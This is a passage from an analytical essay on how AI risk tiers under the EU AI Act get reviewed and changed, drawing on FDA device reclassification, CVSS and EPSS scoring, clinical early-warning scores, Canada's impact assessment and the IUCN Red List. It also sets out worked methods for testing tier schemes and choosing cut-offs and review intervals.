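Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements it must meet in its setting) and its level of performance against those requirements. The fairness constraints and the explanations changed the triage system's profile, so by this test it has become a different system, unless the provider had planned the changes.

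This approach has the advantage that the provider must write down what counts as working properly before anyone disputes it. But taken literally, the test requires the level to be the same at both times, so even an update that improves a system would turn it into a new one. A provider that writes its own profile could also leave out whatever is most likely to change. Ferrario offers the framework as an aid for auditors and hasn't tested it on real disputes.

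The provider in the example has sold licences to twelve hospitals and clinics. If engineers at one hospital alter their copy, test results from the other eleven may no longer apply to it. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for when two copies count as the same system.

Some updates are too small to trigger reclassification but still matter to the people using the system. A doctor may learn over several months when to trust a system's warnings. If the provider then recalibrates it, the same patient data can lead to a different warning without the doctor knowing why. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives several possible reasons. The change may not have been recorded, the record may be in technical documentation that a doctor can't read during a shift, or it may be too technical for the doctor to use.

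Announcing every update wouldn't solve the problem, because users would soon stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers tell users only about changes that pass a threshold for how much they affect whether users should rely on the output. This seems sensible, but they support it with a worked example, not a trial, and someone still has to set the thresholds. Hidden updates also weaken the other triggers, since hospitals and employers are often the first to see a system's effects and can't report a change they don't know about.

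### Review by the calendar

The Commission must check once a year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending, so the review happens even if nobody has noticed a change. The first report from this review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, and recommends no change to Annex III.

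The evidence was already old by then. The Commission had consulted national governments in May and June 2025 and the public until 18 July 2025, and its incident data stopped at the end of May 2025. The review was therefore unlikely to cover a harmful use that spread that autumn.

The incidents came from an OECD database that uses AI to collect reports, mainly from the news. It had 3,791 incidents for the 17 months the Commission studied. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU law, and about 10% involved regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the total. A third of those, or roughly 380 incidents, were in areas on the high-risk list, but a "considerable number" didn't clearly match a listed use. Many of these were political deepfakes. The Commission gave no exact counts because the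 descriptions were often too short to classify. The raters in the Delft experiment also complained about this.

News reports are a poor way to find less visible harms. They may cover an arrest caused by a faulty facial recognition match, but probably not a tutoring program that holds back slower pupils. Yet the Commission decided not to list AI for independent learning partly because it had found no incidents.

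The public consultation received 547 responses, and about 20% of respondents wanted the high-risk list expanded. The European Commission reports that a "substantial number" considered the list adequate, but according to a footnote, it counted everyone who skipped the question in that group.

Most governments that responded thought it was too early to change anything because the high-risk rules didn't apply yet. Two months after the report, legislators postponed those rules to December 2027, so governments can give the same reason at the next review, due in 2026, and probably at the one after that.

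The review did produce a watch list, which includes therapy and companion chatbots, tenant screening, debt collection and some types of insurance. A company that sells one of these systems now has early warning that the system's tier may change.

### Changing the list

The European Commission can add a use to Annex III by a delegated act, an EU rule that doesn't need a full new law. Under Article 7, the use must fall in one of the eight areas already listed and pose a risk at least as great as the uses in the annex. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it wouldn't reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission can also change the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption by delegated act, as it notes in its draft guidelines.

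Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. That is quick for EU legislation. But the Commission can't use a delegated act to add a ninth area. According to the review, most therapy chatbots that aren't medical devices don't match any listed use, and it is doubtful that they belong in any of the eight areas. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the deadline for reviewing the areas themselves is 2 August 2028, and changing them would then require a new law.

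The prohibitions in Article 5 can also be changed only by passing a new law. The ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, is the best test so far of how long that takes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discover that local boys have made fake nude pictures of them with an app |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act without a ban on such apps |
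| June–July 2025 | Several respondents to the Commission's consultation raise the problem |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments to simplify the Act, with no such ban |
| Around New Year 2026 | Users of the social network X get its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, causing an international scandal |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments to the proposal |
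| 20 May 2026 | The yearly review reports that the existing prohibitions don't cover these systems |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament and the Council adopt the final text, including the ban |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms the last date, which is about eleven months after the Grok scandal and more than three years after Almendralejo. Legislators moved quickly once they decided to act, compared with the original Act, which took over three years from proposal to entry into force.

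Lawmakers were also lucky with the timing. The Commission had proposed its simplification package a few weeks before the scandal, and the European Parliament and the Council wanted it in place before the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, so they could add the ban to a law that already had a deadline. If the scandal had come a year later, the Commission would have had to make a new proposal, and the ban would probably have taken much longer.

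The yearly review contributed little to the ban on nudification apps, because Parliament and the Council had already reached a provisional deal on it by the time the report came out. Its legal analysis usefully explains why the older bans on manipulation don't apply. Those cover systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour, whereas the victims of a nudification app don't have to do anything.

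A general image generator can also fall under the new ban without changing, because the safeguards that keep it lawful must match the state of the art, as the European Parliament and Council explain. If other companies develop better filters, a generator that was lawful in January might be unlawful in December. This is a good way to keep up with technology without a new law, but providers have to keep watching what their competitors do.

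### When an authority overrules the provider

Under Article 80, a national authority evaluates a provider's claim to the Article 6(3) exemption if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules by a set deadline. It can fine providers that miss the deadline or deliberately misclassify a system.

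No authority has a record of reclassifying an exempted system, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. One likely weak point in the design is that an authority first has to suspect that a system was wrongly exempted, and the 2026 amendment made that slightly harder. Providers still have to name the condition they rely on in the system's EU database entry, but they no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons. An authority can request the full assessment, but only after it has picked out the system.

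It may also be unclear who should act. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, has exclusive responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. A national authority with doubts about such a system can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which several research and campaign groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computation a model used. The letter is mainly about the largest models, but the concern applies at least as much to a small company's exempted hiring tool, which outsiders may never examine. The 46 uses that the US Department of Homeland Security decided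 were not high-impact after all suggest that organisations will often claim exemptions when they can, though they don't show how many of those claims were wrong.

### Medical devices that change class

US medical device law has a much longer record. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I covers simple devices like bandages. Makers of most class II devices must show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need approval based on their own evidence, which usually includes clinical trials.

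The FDA can move a whole type of device to another class when it has new information. It publishes a proposal, takes comments, consults a panel of experts and issues an order. In June 2018 it proposed a move down from class III to class II for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and some other medical images, and it issued the order in January 2020. In May 2014 it proposed a move up from class II to class III for surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, and it issued that order in January 2016. Each change took about 20 months from proposal to order.

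The longest delays with the mesh came before that procedure, while the FDA was deciding to start it, and afterwards, during the transition. The FDA first warned doctors about complications in October 2008, more than five years before it proposed the change. Companies already selling the mesh then had until July 2018 to apply for approval, and in April 2019 the FDA ordered the last of them to stop selling it. Women continued to receive the product for over ten years after the first warning, and a faster procedure would have shortened that time only a little.

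Reclassifying a whole type of device is too slow for software that changes every few months, so the FDA also approves change plans in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and how they could affect safety. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan doesn't permit new uses, learning without supervision, or replacing the model at will.

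The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version for particular patient groups. This is about as clear as a rule for updates can be, because the targets were fixed before anyone saw the new results.

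*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research by Dabek and colleagues, who found approved change plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including a plan for telling users about changes. Uptake may be low partly because the plans were new. The FDA approved the first one in the third quarter of 2023 and didn't issue final guidance until December 2024. Dabek and colleagues think there are other barriers that haven't been identified. One may be that manufacturers have to predict their changes when they apply, which is hard for the most innovative products.

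Change plans also don't address devices that get worse without an update. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, and according to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation. If a locked model slowly becomes less accurate as the patient population changes, the FDA's adverse event database won't show it, because no one has to report gradual decline.

### Scores that separate the flaw from the setting

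Security teams address the problem of one tier for many settings by starting with a shared score and adjusting it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the industry body FIRST, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A base score describes the flaw itself and is the same for everyone. Each organisation can then adjust it for its own network and for whether attackers are known to be using the flaw.

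In version 3.1, the base score for a flaw that affects only one component is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × interaction

C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a high loss counts as 0.56. The other values are higher when an attack is easier. The table shows the worst kind of flaw in this group, first in general and then on a test server that holds unimportant data and that attackers can reach only from the local network. The low importance of the data halves C, I and A.

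| | Base score | On the test server |
|---|---|---|
| C, I and A | 0.56 each | 0.28 each |
| Impact | 5.87 | 4.02 |
| Route of attack | 0.85 (internet) | 0.62 (local network) |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Score | 9.8, critical | 6.9, medium |

The flaw drops two levels, from critical to medium, for a reason anyone can see, and nobody has to dispute the base score. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaces the formula with a lookup table but still separates the base score from the local one. A similar scheme for AI could have let the sepsis model keep one general rating and get a higher-risk local rating at the hospitals where it performed badly.

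In practice, many organisations use only the base score, because the local adjustment requires an up-to-date record of every machine and what it is for. FIRST tried to discourage this in version 4.0 by naming scores according to the parts they include. Even base scores can be late. In February 2024 the US National Vulnerability Database, which many companies rely on for base scores, sharply cut back its analysis and left thousands of new flaws unscored for months.

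### Scores that update themselves

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates every day how likely attackers are to use each known flaw in the next 30 days. When FIRST compared the third version of the model with CVSS base scores, the difference was large:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those that attackers used | Share of all used flaws that the rule caught |
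|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS base score of 7 or more | 57% | 4% | 82% |
| Fix every flaw with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65% | 63% |

A team that follows EPSS has about a twentieth of the work it would have under the other rule, but it misses 37% of the flaws that attackers use, compared with 18%. The comparison measures how well each score predicts attacks, not whether companies that follow EPSS suffer fewer break-ins.

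A daily score also changes often, sometimes without any change in the danger. When FIRST introduced new versions of the model in March 2023 and March 2025, many scores jumped overnight. Frequent changes are tolerable when the duty is to install a patch, which may take an afternoon. They would be unworkable if each change could start or cancel a duty to write technical documentation that takes months.

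Hospitals use early-warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse. Britain's National Early Warning Score gives points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and two more if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review and a total of 7 triggers an emergency response. The score also determines how often nurses should measure again, from every 12 hours at a score of 0 to at least every hour at 5 or 6. This sensibly puts the most effort into the patients whose tier is most likely to matter.

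Small changes can still alter the result. A patient with a breathing rate of 22, an oxygen level of 94% and a pulse of 112 scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and needs an urgent review. If the pulse is 108, the score is 4 and the patient doesn't need one.

The evidence that such systems save lives is mixed. In the 2005 MERIT trial, Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to carry on as before or to introduce emergency teams, which staff called when a patient's vital signs crossed set limits. Calls to the teams rose, but cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths didn't fall substantially. Bedoya and colleagues (2019) studied automatic alerts from the National Early Warning Score at an American hospital system. Nurses generally ignored the alerts, and patients' outcomes didn't noticeably improve.

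Escobar and colleagues (2020) found a better result at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, which introduced an automated score at 19 hospitals in stages. Patients who reached the alert level were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals where the system was running. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. Specialist nurses working remotely checked each alert first and contacted the hospital only if it seemed justified. This screening may have mattered more than the score, and an AI regulator that receives thousands of automatic alerts would need something similar.

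### Canada's repeated questionnaire

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a new automated system to make or support decisions about people. The online questionnaire produces a score and one of four impact levels. At levels III and IV, a human has to make the final decision. Departments must review the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change.

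Repeating the assessment is fairly easy, and the public can read the published results. But the department that wants the system also answers the questions. If its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the impact score, which can lower the system's level. A system that scores 55% would be at level III, which starts just above 50%, but the deduction lowers its score to about 47%. That puts it at level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

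There is a case for giving points for safeguards, because safeguards reduce risk and departments should have a reason to adopt them. But the points depend on the department's own answers about topics like consultation and testing, so a department just above a cutoff has a strong incentive to answer favourably. When a repeated assessment gives a lower level, outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards improved or the department just answered more confidently.

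### The case for leaving tiers fixed

Given these problems, there is a case for not reclassifying at all. Companies plan products years ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Every reassessment costs money, which burdens small companies most. If people can reopen a tier, they can also bargain over it, and the company with the most at stake will usually spend the most on lawyers.

The EU's record gives only limited support to the first of these arguments. Companies with hiring tools have known since 2024 that recruitment is on the high-risk list, and no yearly review has changed that. But they didn't know when the duties would start. The amendment that postponed the duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have applied. The European Parliament and Council also rewrote the definition of "safety component" because, in their view, the old one was too unclear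 for providers to tell whether it covered their systems.

A better argument for fixed tiers is the burden of reassessment. Medical device manufacturers have frozen their models to avoid it, and only a few have used the change plans that were supposed to help. Nurses ignored alerts that came too often. However, a fixed tier can shift the burden to other people. Mesh manufacturers faced no stricter class for more than seven years after the first warning, while patients were injured, and the AI Act's original list of prohibitions did not help the girls in Almendralejo.

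The Canadian deduction and the Article 6(3) exemption both let an organisation argue its own system into a lower tier. A fixed list without exemptions would prevent this, but companies would lobby harder over the list itself. Rules in machinery law have already replaced most of the AI Act's direct duties for machinery makers. Such lobbying is at least more visible than a provider's private decision about its own product, and a single company can rarely change the law alone. This is a fairly good reason to keep the wording of the tiers stable and hard to change, but a much weaker reason never to check whether a particular system is still in the right tier.

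## Testing a tier scheme and setting a reclassification rule

Rechecking a system's tier only helps if the check is fairly reliable. A regulator or company can measure that reliability with a small experiment and use the error rates to help decide how often to review systems. The numbers in this procedure are illustrative, except for the results of named studies.

### Ten systems in four versions

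A test of a tier scheme can start with ten short descriptions of AI systems, which researchers call vignettes. Each has a base version and three variants that each change one fact. *Vignette Research Methodology* explains that changing one characteristic while keeping the rest the same isolates its effect on people's decisions.

The descriptions should include the facts that raters would otherwise have to guess. For the AI Act, the questions in Schnitzer and colleagues' tool make a good checklist. They cover, for example, whether the system's output is for use in the EU, whether a product law requires an outside assessment, and whether the system profiles people. Past disputes about tiers are a good source of facts to vary. *Development of a methodology for measuring the quality of statutory social workers’* describes a study of elder abuse that took its facts from a systematic review and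 a panel of professionals.

Here is one set of four, with tiers that follow the Commission's draft guidelines:

| Version of a CV tool | Tier | Risk compared with the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base: puts applicants' qualifications in a searchable database for 1,000 applicants a year | Exempt | |
| Also judges each applicant's suitability | High-risk | Higher |
| Handles 100,000 applicants a year | Exempt | Higher |
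| Runs on a different company's servers | Exempt | Probably the same |

A reference panel, separate from the raters, decides which changes should matter. Before any discussion, each member should answer two questions about each change alone: whether the tier changes under the rule, and whether the risk changes. In the third version, a rater who keeps the tool exempt has applied the rule correctly, but the rule doesn't account for a hundredfold increase in the number of people affected. A panel that answered only the first question would miss this problem.

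The panel won't always agree. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts read the documentation of two open source systems, a hiring tool and a segmentation tool. All five classified the hiring tool as high-risk. For the segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell. Cases that divide the panel should stay in the test, but a rater's answers to them shouldn't count as right or wrong. The scenarios that Davvetas and colleagues published could reduce the number of new cases to write, once a panel has classified them.

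The next step is to recruit 20 raters and give each of them one version of every system, so that each version gets five ratings. A rater who saw all four versions would quickly notice which fact changes between them. The raters should work alone, without knowing the system's current tier, and get the descriptions in different orders. In *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021) also recommend hiding the purpose of the study and having experts check that the cases are credible. Few of the 21 healthcare studies they reviewed had evaluated credibility, and they rated only ten as good overall.

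Changing one fact at a time can't show what happens when two individually harmless changes combine, as when the border authority linked its statistics to a program that picks out travellers. Testing every combination soon requires too many versions. One fact with two possible values and three with four each already make 128, according to *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, which describes how to divide such a set among respondents. A small test could instead add a few combinations that people in the field find worrying.

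### Agreement, missed changes and false flips

A test of a tier scheme should report three results separately. The first is how far the raters agree on the same version, given as a percentage, an alpha and the full table of answers. Alpha alone can mislead, as kappa can. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, the experts also checked facts that a software tool had extracted. They answered "yes" 62 times out of 72, yet alpha was −0.03.

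The other two results are missed changes, where the tier should have changed but didn't, and false flips, where it changed without good reason. Suppose the panel says that 12 of the 30 changed facts should alter the tier, and that the majority of the five raters decides the tier of each version:

| | Raters changed the tier | Raters kept the tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier should change | 8 | 4 (missed changes) | 12 |
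| Tier should stay | 5 (false flips) | 13 | 18 |

The raters missed 33% of the relevant changes and wrongly changed the tier in 28% of the other cases. Overall, they were right about 21 of the 30 changes, or 70%. But raters who ignored every change would have been right 60% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a scheme responds to changes.

With only 12 relevant changes, the 95% confidence interval for the missed share runs from about 10% to 65%. Even that is too narrow, because each person rated ten systems and ratings by the same person tend to be related. Sheringham and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. A test of this size can reveal a badly worded question, but a regulator would need many more systems to show that a scheme works.

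Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new model moves patients between risk categories. One of their measures is the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* defines as:

NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)]

"Up" and "down" mean moves to a higher or lower category, and the event is the outcome the model is meant to predict. The first bracket increases when patients who have the event move up, and the second increases when patients who don't have it move down.

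A net reclassification total can hide large differences between its two parts, the score for people who had the outcome and the score for people who didn't. *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* compared two models for predicting unplanned returns to hospital with a third that is a near-standard in Switzerland. Epic's model scored +71.54% for patients who came back and −67.24% for patients who didn't, so it mostly moved patients to higher risk whether or not they returned. The other model, LACE+, scored +1.01% and +3.27%. The totals were almost the same, at 0.043 for Epic's model and 0.042 for LACE+. Someone comparing two tier schemes by their totals alone could miss a similar difference.

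The medical studies also include data on who had the event. A test of tiers can usually compare them only with the panel's opinion, so it measures agreement with experts rather than success in predicting harm.

### How rater error limits frequent review

Suppose that there are two tiers and that each rating is wrong 20% of the time. This is optimistic for AI, since the raters at Delft were wrong about a third of the time even on clear systems. Two ratings of an unchanged system differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

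2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

If a single rater assigns the wrong tier 20% of the time, independently at each review, almost a third of unchanged systems would get a different tier at the next review. A majority of three independent raters is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. With majority ratings, the tier would change for 2 × 0.104 × 0.896 ≈ 0.19, or about 19%, of unchanged systems.

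| Raters at each review | Tier is wrong | Two reviews of an unchanged system differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 3 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% |

These figures assume raters make their mistakes independently. If three raters discuss a case and all adopt the same mistake, their majority vote is no more accurate than one rater's judgment, and the figure stays at 32%.

Other shared errors make a scheme look stable even when it puts many systems in the wrong tier. Suppose the wording of a rule leads every rater to the wrong tier for 10% of systems, and each rater is independently wrong about 11% of the time on the rest. Each rating is still wrong 20% of the time. But two groups of three raters now reach different majority ratings only 6% of the time, while each group's majority still puts 13% of systems in the wrong tier. Adding raters can't reduce that share below 10%. Repeating the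 ratings doesn't reveal these shared errors either, which is the main reason to have a reference panel.

Doctors who monitor blood pressure also have to separate real changes from noise. Rose, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *How often should self-monitoring of blood pressure be repeated?*, used data from 582 patients on stable medication to model repeat measurements. The threshold for concern was a systolic pressure of 135, and the table is for a patient whose true pressure starts at 130.

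| Time until the next test | Chance of a reading above the threshold | Truly above | Falsely above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| 6 months | 18.4% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| 12 months | 25.6% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

After three months, almost every high reading is a false alarm, and real ones don't outnumber false alarms until the 12-month test. Rose and colleagues therefore suggest yearly testing for most patients whose blood pressure is under control. The chance of a false alarm also depends heavily on how far the patient starts from the threshold. For a patient who starts at 125, it is only 2.2% after three months.

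*Diabetes screening intervals based on risk stratification* applies this idea to blood sugar tests with a rule to wait until real change causes more variation than noise does. For a rough equivalent with tiers, suppose that a system's correct tier changes 0.5 times a year on average. The chance of at least one change within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−0.5t), which reaches the 19% false-flip rate for three raters after about five months and the 32% rate for one rater after about nine months. If reviews come more often than that, a new tier is more likely to result from noise than from a real change.

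Quarterly review by three raters would give an unchanged system about 0.75 false flips a year (4 × 0.19), which is more than the 0.5 real changes. The organisation can avoid most of the false flips by checking whether the list of users, the purpose, the model or the supervision has changed before anyone rates the system again. If all four are the same as last time, the tier stays. This would preserve any mistake in the first rating, so the organisation should also have new raters classify a random sample of unchanged systems each year.

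### Where to put the cut-off

When raters are unsure which of two tiers is right, the costs of the two possible mistakes can determine how sure they need to be. Suppose the stricter tier's duties cost €30,000 and would prevent €300,000 of harm if the system really is high-risk:

| | System is high-risk | System isn't high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter tier | €30,000 for the duties | €30,000 for the duties |
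| Lighter tier | €300,000 of preventable harm | No cost |

Over-classifying wastes €30,000. Under-classifying costs €270,000, because it leads to €300,000 of harm but saves the €30,000. If *p* is the probability that the system is high-risk, the stricter tier is better when the expected cost of under-classifying is larger:

p × 270,000 > (1 − p) × 30,000

p > 30,000 / (30,000 + 270,000) = 10%

In general, the cut-off is the loss from over-classifying divided by the sum of the losses from over-classifying and under-classifying. A weather service can use the same formula to decide when to issue a warning. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives it for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill.

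The calculation should include only the harm that the duties would prevent, so a dangerous system doesn't justify a stricter tier unless the duties would work. If they prevented €60,000 of harm instead of €300,000, the cut-off would rise to 50%. If they prevented less than €30,000, they wouldn't be worth imposing even on a system that is certainly high-risk.

Many people will find it hard to value harms like discrimination in euros. A committee can instead decide how many harmless systems it would put through the duties to avoid missing one dangerous system, and calculate the cut-off from that number. As *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* points out, a cut-off of *p* treats one miss as equal to (1 − p)/p false alarms. A cut-off of 10% therefore treats one miss as equal to nine false alarms, and a committee that would accept 99 false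 alarms to avoid one miss should set the cut-off at 1%.

The answer depends on who gives it, because people weigh the two mistakes differently, as Rousson and Zumbrunn note of doctors and patients. The conflict is sharper for AI because the provider pays to meet the duties while other people suffer most of the harm. A provider that counted only its own costs would choose a much higher cut-off, so the people who write the scheme should set it. A provider also cannot use the formula to leave a tier that the law assigns. The formula is more useful for company schemes and for legislators deciding where a tier should begin.

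Costs can also help in choosing between two forms for raters. The raters in the example above missed 4 changes and made 5 false flips. Suppose a second form leads to 2 missed changes and 12 false flips, and that all of these mistakes concern moves to the stricter tier. Mistakes with the first form cost 4 × €270,000 + 5 × €30,000 = €1.23 million. Mistakes with the second cost €900,000, even though there are 14 of them instead of 9. *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments* (Kerr, Wang and colleagues, 2013) recommends a measure of this kind, called net benefit, over the NRI when researchers want a single number.

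The weakest part of the method is *p*, because raters agree poorly about likelihood. It helps to average several independent estimates and publish their range. The Red List, which sorts species by extinction risk, has a good procedure for handling such uncertainty. According to Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, assessors can enter a range for any uncertain figure, such as population size. This may produce several plausible categories, in which case the assessors choose one according to their tolerance for risk and report the others too.

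### A lower cut-off for moving down

A system whose estimated probability stays close to 10% could change tier at almost every review. A second, lower cut-off for moving back down prevents most of these changes. The table compares the two designs over six yearly reviews of the same system.

| Year | Estimated probability | One cut-off at 10% | Up above 10%, down below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | Lighter | Lighter |
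| 2 | 11% | Stricter | Stricter |
| 3 | 9% | Lighter | Stricter |
| 4 | 12% | Stricter | Stricter |
| 5 | 7% | Lighter | Stricter |
| 6 | 4% | Lighter | Lighter |

The tier changes four times with one cut-off and twice with two. The costs of switching can justify the 5% cut-off for moving down. Suppose the €30,000 and €300,000 are yearly amounts and moving down costs €15,000, because staff have to change their procedures and may have to rebuild the safeguards later. Moving down then saves an average of €30,000 − *p* × €300,000 a year, which exceeds €15,000 only if *p* is below 5%.

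By the same arithmetic, a cost of moving up would raise the upper cut-off above 10%. But it seems fair to leave it at 10%, because waiting to move up puts other people at risk, while waiting to move down mostly costs the provider money.

Some schemes get a similar effect by requiring a delay. Under the *Red List Guidelines* (2025) of the IUCN, the conservation body that publishes the list, a species moves to a higher category immediately but can move down only after five years of not meeting the higher category's criteria.

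Lowering a risk classification too early can be dangerous. The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, was moved from endangered to a lower category in 1996. Its population soon fell by 90%, and by 2008 it was critically endangered. Conservation efforts may have ended too soon, according to a study reported in Mongabay's *study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025). One case doesn't show how often this happens, but an AI provider that dismantles its monitoring after a good year takes a similar risk.

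The EU's Digital Services Act also has built-in delays. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have four months to meet extra duties after the European Commission designates them. The Commission revokes a designation only if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. A service can move up quickly. Shein opened its marketplace to other sellers in June 2023, reported 108 million users in February 2024 and was designated two months later, according to the European Commission's *application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). By November 2025 the Commission had made 25 designations and ended one, so the rule for moving down has had little use.

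Stable tiers react late, which could make them less accurate. Cantor and Mann (2006), in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, discuss this problem for the credit ratings of Moody's, where they worked. Investors want stable ratings because a change can force them to act in ways that are costly to reverse. But Kiff and Kisser (2018), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, found no evidence of such a trade-off in a large set of banks' internal ratings, which suggests that ignoring short-term movements may reduce accuracy only a little. However, AI raters seldom get feedback as clear as banks get when borrowers fail to repay.

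A slow rule for moving down can also be unfair to a provider that has really made its system safer. If a company removes the function that ranks applicants, and anyone can confirm that it is gone, a delay achieves nothing and discourages such improvements. The lower cut-off and the waiting period should therefore apply only to estimates that fluctuate. Corrections of obvious mistakes shouldn't have to wait either, an exception IUCN also makes. But a second independent panel should confirm an uncertain result before anyone acts on it. *Variability in non-invasive tests* similarly advises doctors to repeat a liver test before an important decision. If each panel of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, two panels wrongly approve the same move only about 1% of the time.

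### How often to review

Web search engines have to decide how often to revisit pages that change without notice. The mathematics is the same for tiers. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, assume that changes arrive at random at a steady average rate λ. The chance that nothing has changed by time *t* after a review is then e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval *I* between reviews gives the share of time that the tier is up to date:

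share up to date = (1 − e^(−r)) / r, where r = λ × I

With 0.5 relevant changes a year and yearly reviews, r is 0.5 and the share of time the tier is up to date is 0.393/0.5 ≈ 0.79, so it is out of date about 21% of the time. With quarterly reviews, r is 0.125 and the tier is out of date 6% of the time.

Triggers can do as well with much less work. Suppose 80% of relevant changes trigger an immediate review, for instance because the provider must report any new purpose or model replacement. Only 0.1 changes a year then wait for the yearly review, so r is 0.1 and the tier is out of date about 5% of the time.

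| Schedule | Tier out of date | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21% | 1 |
| Every six months | 12% | 2 |
| Quarterly | 6% | 4 |
| Yearly, plus triggers that catch 40% of changes | 14% | 1.2 |
| Yearly, plus triggers that catch 80% of changes | 5% | 1.4 |
| Triggers that catch 80% of changes, with no fixed reviews | 20% | 0.4 |

The last row is calculated differently because, without fixed reviews, a missed change stays uncorrected until a later change triggers a review. The tier goes out of date at a rate of 0.1 a year and is corrected at a rate of 0.4 a year, so in the long run it is out of date 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% of the time. This is about as bad as yearly review alone, so even good triggers need regular reviews as well.

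Catching 80% of changes may be unrealistic, because many triggers in existing laws depend on providers, who may not know, or want to know, how their customers use a system. If the triggers catch only 40%, quarterly review keeps the tier up to date more of the time, though with more false flips. An organisation can estimate its own figure by counting how many of the changes found at yearly reviews should have triggered a review earlier.

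The formula also assumes that every review is immediate and correct. If reviews used the majority-of-three rule from earlier, even a tier reviewed every day would be wrong about 10% of the time. The formula also counts a tier as out of date after any change, even if a second change makes the old tier right again.

The steady rate of change is the least realistic assumption for AI. When a developer releases a new model, hundreds of products that depend on it may change in the same week. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, by Li, Cline and Loguinov, studies the more general problem without assuming this kind of random arrival. In practice, a release that affects many systems is a good trigger for reclassification, and outsiders can see it.

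Regular reviews work better than irregular ones. If reviews average one a year but happen at purely random times, the tier is up to date 1/(1 + r) of the time, according to Cho and Garcia-Molina. It would then be out of date 33% of the time instead of 21%.

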